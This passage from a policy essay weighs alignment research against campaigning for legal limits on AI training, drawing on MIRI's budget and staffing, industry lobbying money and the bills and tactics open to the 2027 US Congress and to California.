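Research and campaigning need different skills, and an organisation that tries both can easily do both badly. One of Bourgon's supporters raised this concern about MIRI, which was asking people to do politics after hiring them for their technical ability and their hope of solving alignment. The problem is much smaller for the field as a whole, because some organisations can do research while others campaign. They only need to talk often enough to avoid drafting mistakes, such as a law that accidentally bans fine-tuning.

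A campaign can also discourage researchers. A critic of MIRI's change of strategy predicted that the new strategy would gain little political influence but would dissuade people from technical work. Suppose that a campaign raises the chance of a long ban by 0.1 points but, by spreading the message that alignment is hopeless, lowers the chance that research succeeds by 1 point. The campaign then reduces P by 0.31 points under the first set of beliefs in the example and raises it by about 0.015 points under the pessimist's. Campaigners who aren't sure of their pessimism can avoid most of this harm by arguing that researchers need more time, which is a more encouraging message.

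The companies that a legal limit would restrain pay many researchers' salaries and control the best models, so researchers who criticise them may fear losing their income and their access to those models. Scholz made clear that he wasn't speaking for his employer, and Carlsmith says the same about his own essays. Staff at both companies can therefore speak in public, but we can't tell from these two cases how many others keep quiet. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, so safety-minded researchers also help the company hire and compete, even if they personally want a slower race.

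With the first set of beliefs in the example, raising r by one point does as much good as raising s by 1.7 points. A researcher who joins a company should therefore still do good overall unless the move harms the prospects of a short limit more than 1.7 times as much as it helps research. That seems unlikely for one engineer, but it could be true of a famous scientist whose presence at the company reassures legislators.

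A company can cut off a critic's access without announcing a punishment, by inviting someone else to test its next model. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that even well-meaning companies find it expensive and annoying to give evaluators full access, so they have an easy excuse for giving less to an evaluator they dislike. A law could reduce this problem by giving independent researchers the right to examine models, regardless of the researchers' politics. People who fear that researchers will lose access because of advocacy therefore have a good reason to campaign for that law first.

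Poorly judged campaigns can also do harm outside the field. Carlsmith lists backlash and polarisation among the dangers, since a failed demand could turn limits on AI into one party's cause and make later limits harder to pass. Republican and Democratic voters so far hold similar views of AI, an advantage that campaigners could easily lose.

### Money and staff

There are no reliable totals for spending or staff in either research or advocacy. AI companies don't publish comparable alignment budgets, and many of their employees work on security, products and alignment at once. MIRI publishes more detail than most organizations.

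| MIRI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yearly spending, 2019 to 2024 | $5.4 million to $7.7 million |
| Expected spending in 2025 | $7.1 million |
| Median budget for 2026 | About $8 million |
| Of which outreach | $3.2 million |
| Of which research, largely on governance | $2.3 million |
| Of which operations | $2.6 million |
| Communications staff at the end of 2025 | About seven |

MIRI's total spending has hardly changed since it was mainly a research organisation, so its advocacy has largely replaced its research. Its first fundraiser in six years raised just over $1.8 million and secured all the matching money on offer, but the target was $6 million. MIRI had warned that it didn't know how many of its former funders would pay for communications and governance.

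Leading the Future, an industry political group, had raised more than $100 million by June 2026, Axios reported, about 14 times what MIRI expected to spend in total in 2025. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* lists the venture capital firm a16z among the group's backers. Public First, on the other side, also has large sums, but it doesn't have to spend any of the money supporting a halt.

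These figures could favour advocacy, since a field with seven communications staff at its best-known organisation may have cheap opportunities left. But a few million dollars may achieve little against an opponent with a hundred million, and alignment research faces no such opponent. The figures also omit the largest item on the research side, the staff that Anthropic moved to alignment, security and related work during its delay. They outnumber MIRI's communications team many times over and will probably do much of the field's research whatever donors decide. Donors' money is likely to matter more for independent researchers, who can publish findings that a company would rather not publish.

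### What the new Congress could pass

Congress can't enact a strict limit on training soon unless President Trump changes his mind or many Republicans defy him. The Democrats' new majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) concludes that Congress can investigate, fund, delay and decline, but is unlikely to enact a different AI policy without the President's signature.

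Several bills that bear on training await the Congress that meets in January 2027.

| Proposal | What it would do about training | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development until a new department has rules, and ban superintelligence for good | Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist | Rep. Ro Khanna plans to introduce it |
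| FRONTIER Act | Allow emergency orders against development that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Eleven cosponsors from both parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing before training, but require developers to be able to shut systems down | Rep. Ted Lieu plans to push for it |

TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports Sanders's plan to revive his bill. His new allies include Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day, and incoming senator Abdul El-Sayed, whose own framework would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. But the Senate sent the last version of Sanders's bill to its Commerce Committee, which Senator Maria Cantwell is now in line to chair. Her framework, described in National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI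 Rules?*, asks for enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and incident reports. None of these measures would stop a training run, so Sanders may have trouble getting his bill out of committee, even before it faces a filibuster or a veto.

The FRONTIER Act has a better chance because the filibuster favours bipartisan bills, and the act has gained seven cosponsors since July. National Law Review still gives the best odds to narrower measures on children's online safety and chip exports. It suggests that a comprehensive AI law may stay out of reach without a major incident, as attention turns to the 2028 presidential election, but also that Republicans might soften after losing so badly. On November 9, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. That majority is large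 enough to override a veto, but senators agree much more easily about electricity bills than about superintelligence.

Wiblin describes four ways for Congress to make progress despite the veto:

1. Pass measures that already have very broad support, such as better protection of model weights against Chinese theft.
2. Attach provisions to bills the President can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill.
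3. Hold up nominees for senior posts whose views on AI are far from the Senate's.
4. Hold hearings and demand information from the companies.

The measure on model weights could become a limit on training. Wiblin suggests that a law could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. That would be a conditional limit, though the condition would concern theft, not alignment. Such a law might pass because Republicans who distrust safety rules want to keep American models away from China. Once companies had to meet one condition before a training run, a later Congress could add others.

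Wiblin's top priority for a defence or budget bill is money for the government body that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale predicts in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that Congress will ask how recent changes in the center's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence. More money for government examiners would help both alignment research and any future limit on training, and people can support it without agreeing on whether to have a limit. Alignment researchers who dislike politics could usefully support it.

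Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. If the companies agree and Congress shares enough technical detail, researchers could learn about failures that companies now describe months later or not at all. Companies that expect awkward publicity might look less hard for incidents, so the reports will be more useful if outside evaluators can look for them too.

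States remain free to go further. Congress is now much less likely to override their laws, and Wiblin wants California to take big steps as a stopgap until Congress can act. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, is moving to the House of Representatives, where he plans to push for independently verified safety standards. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a different governor would decide whether to sign any bill that revives SB 1047's conditions on starting a training run.
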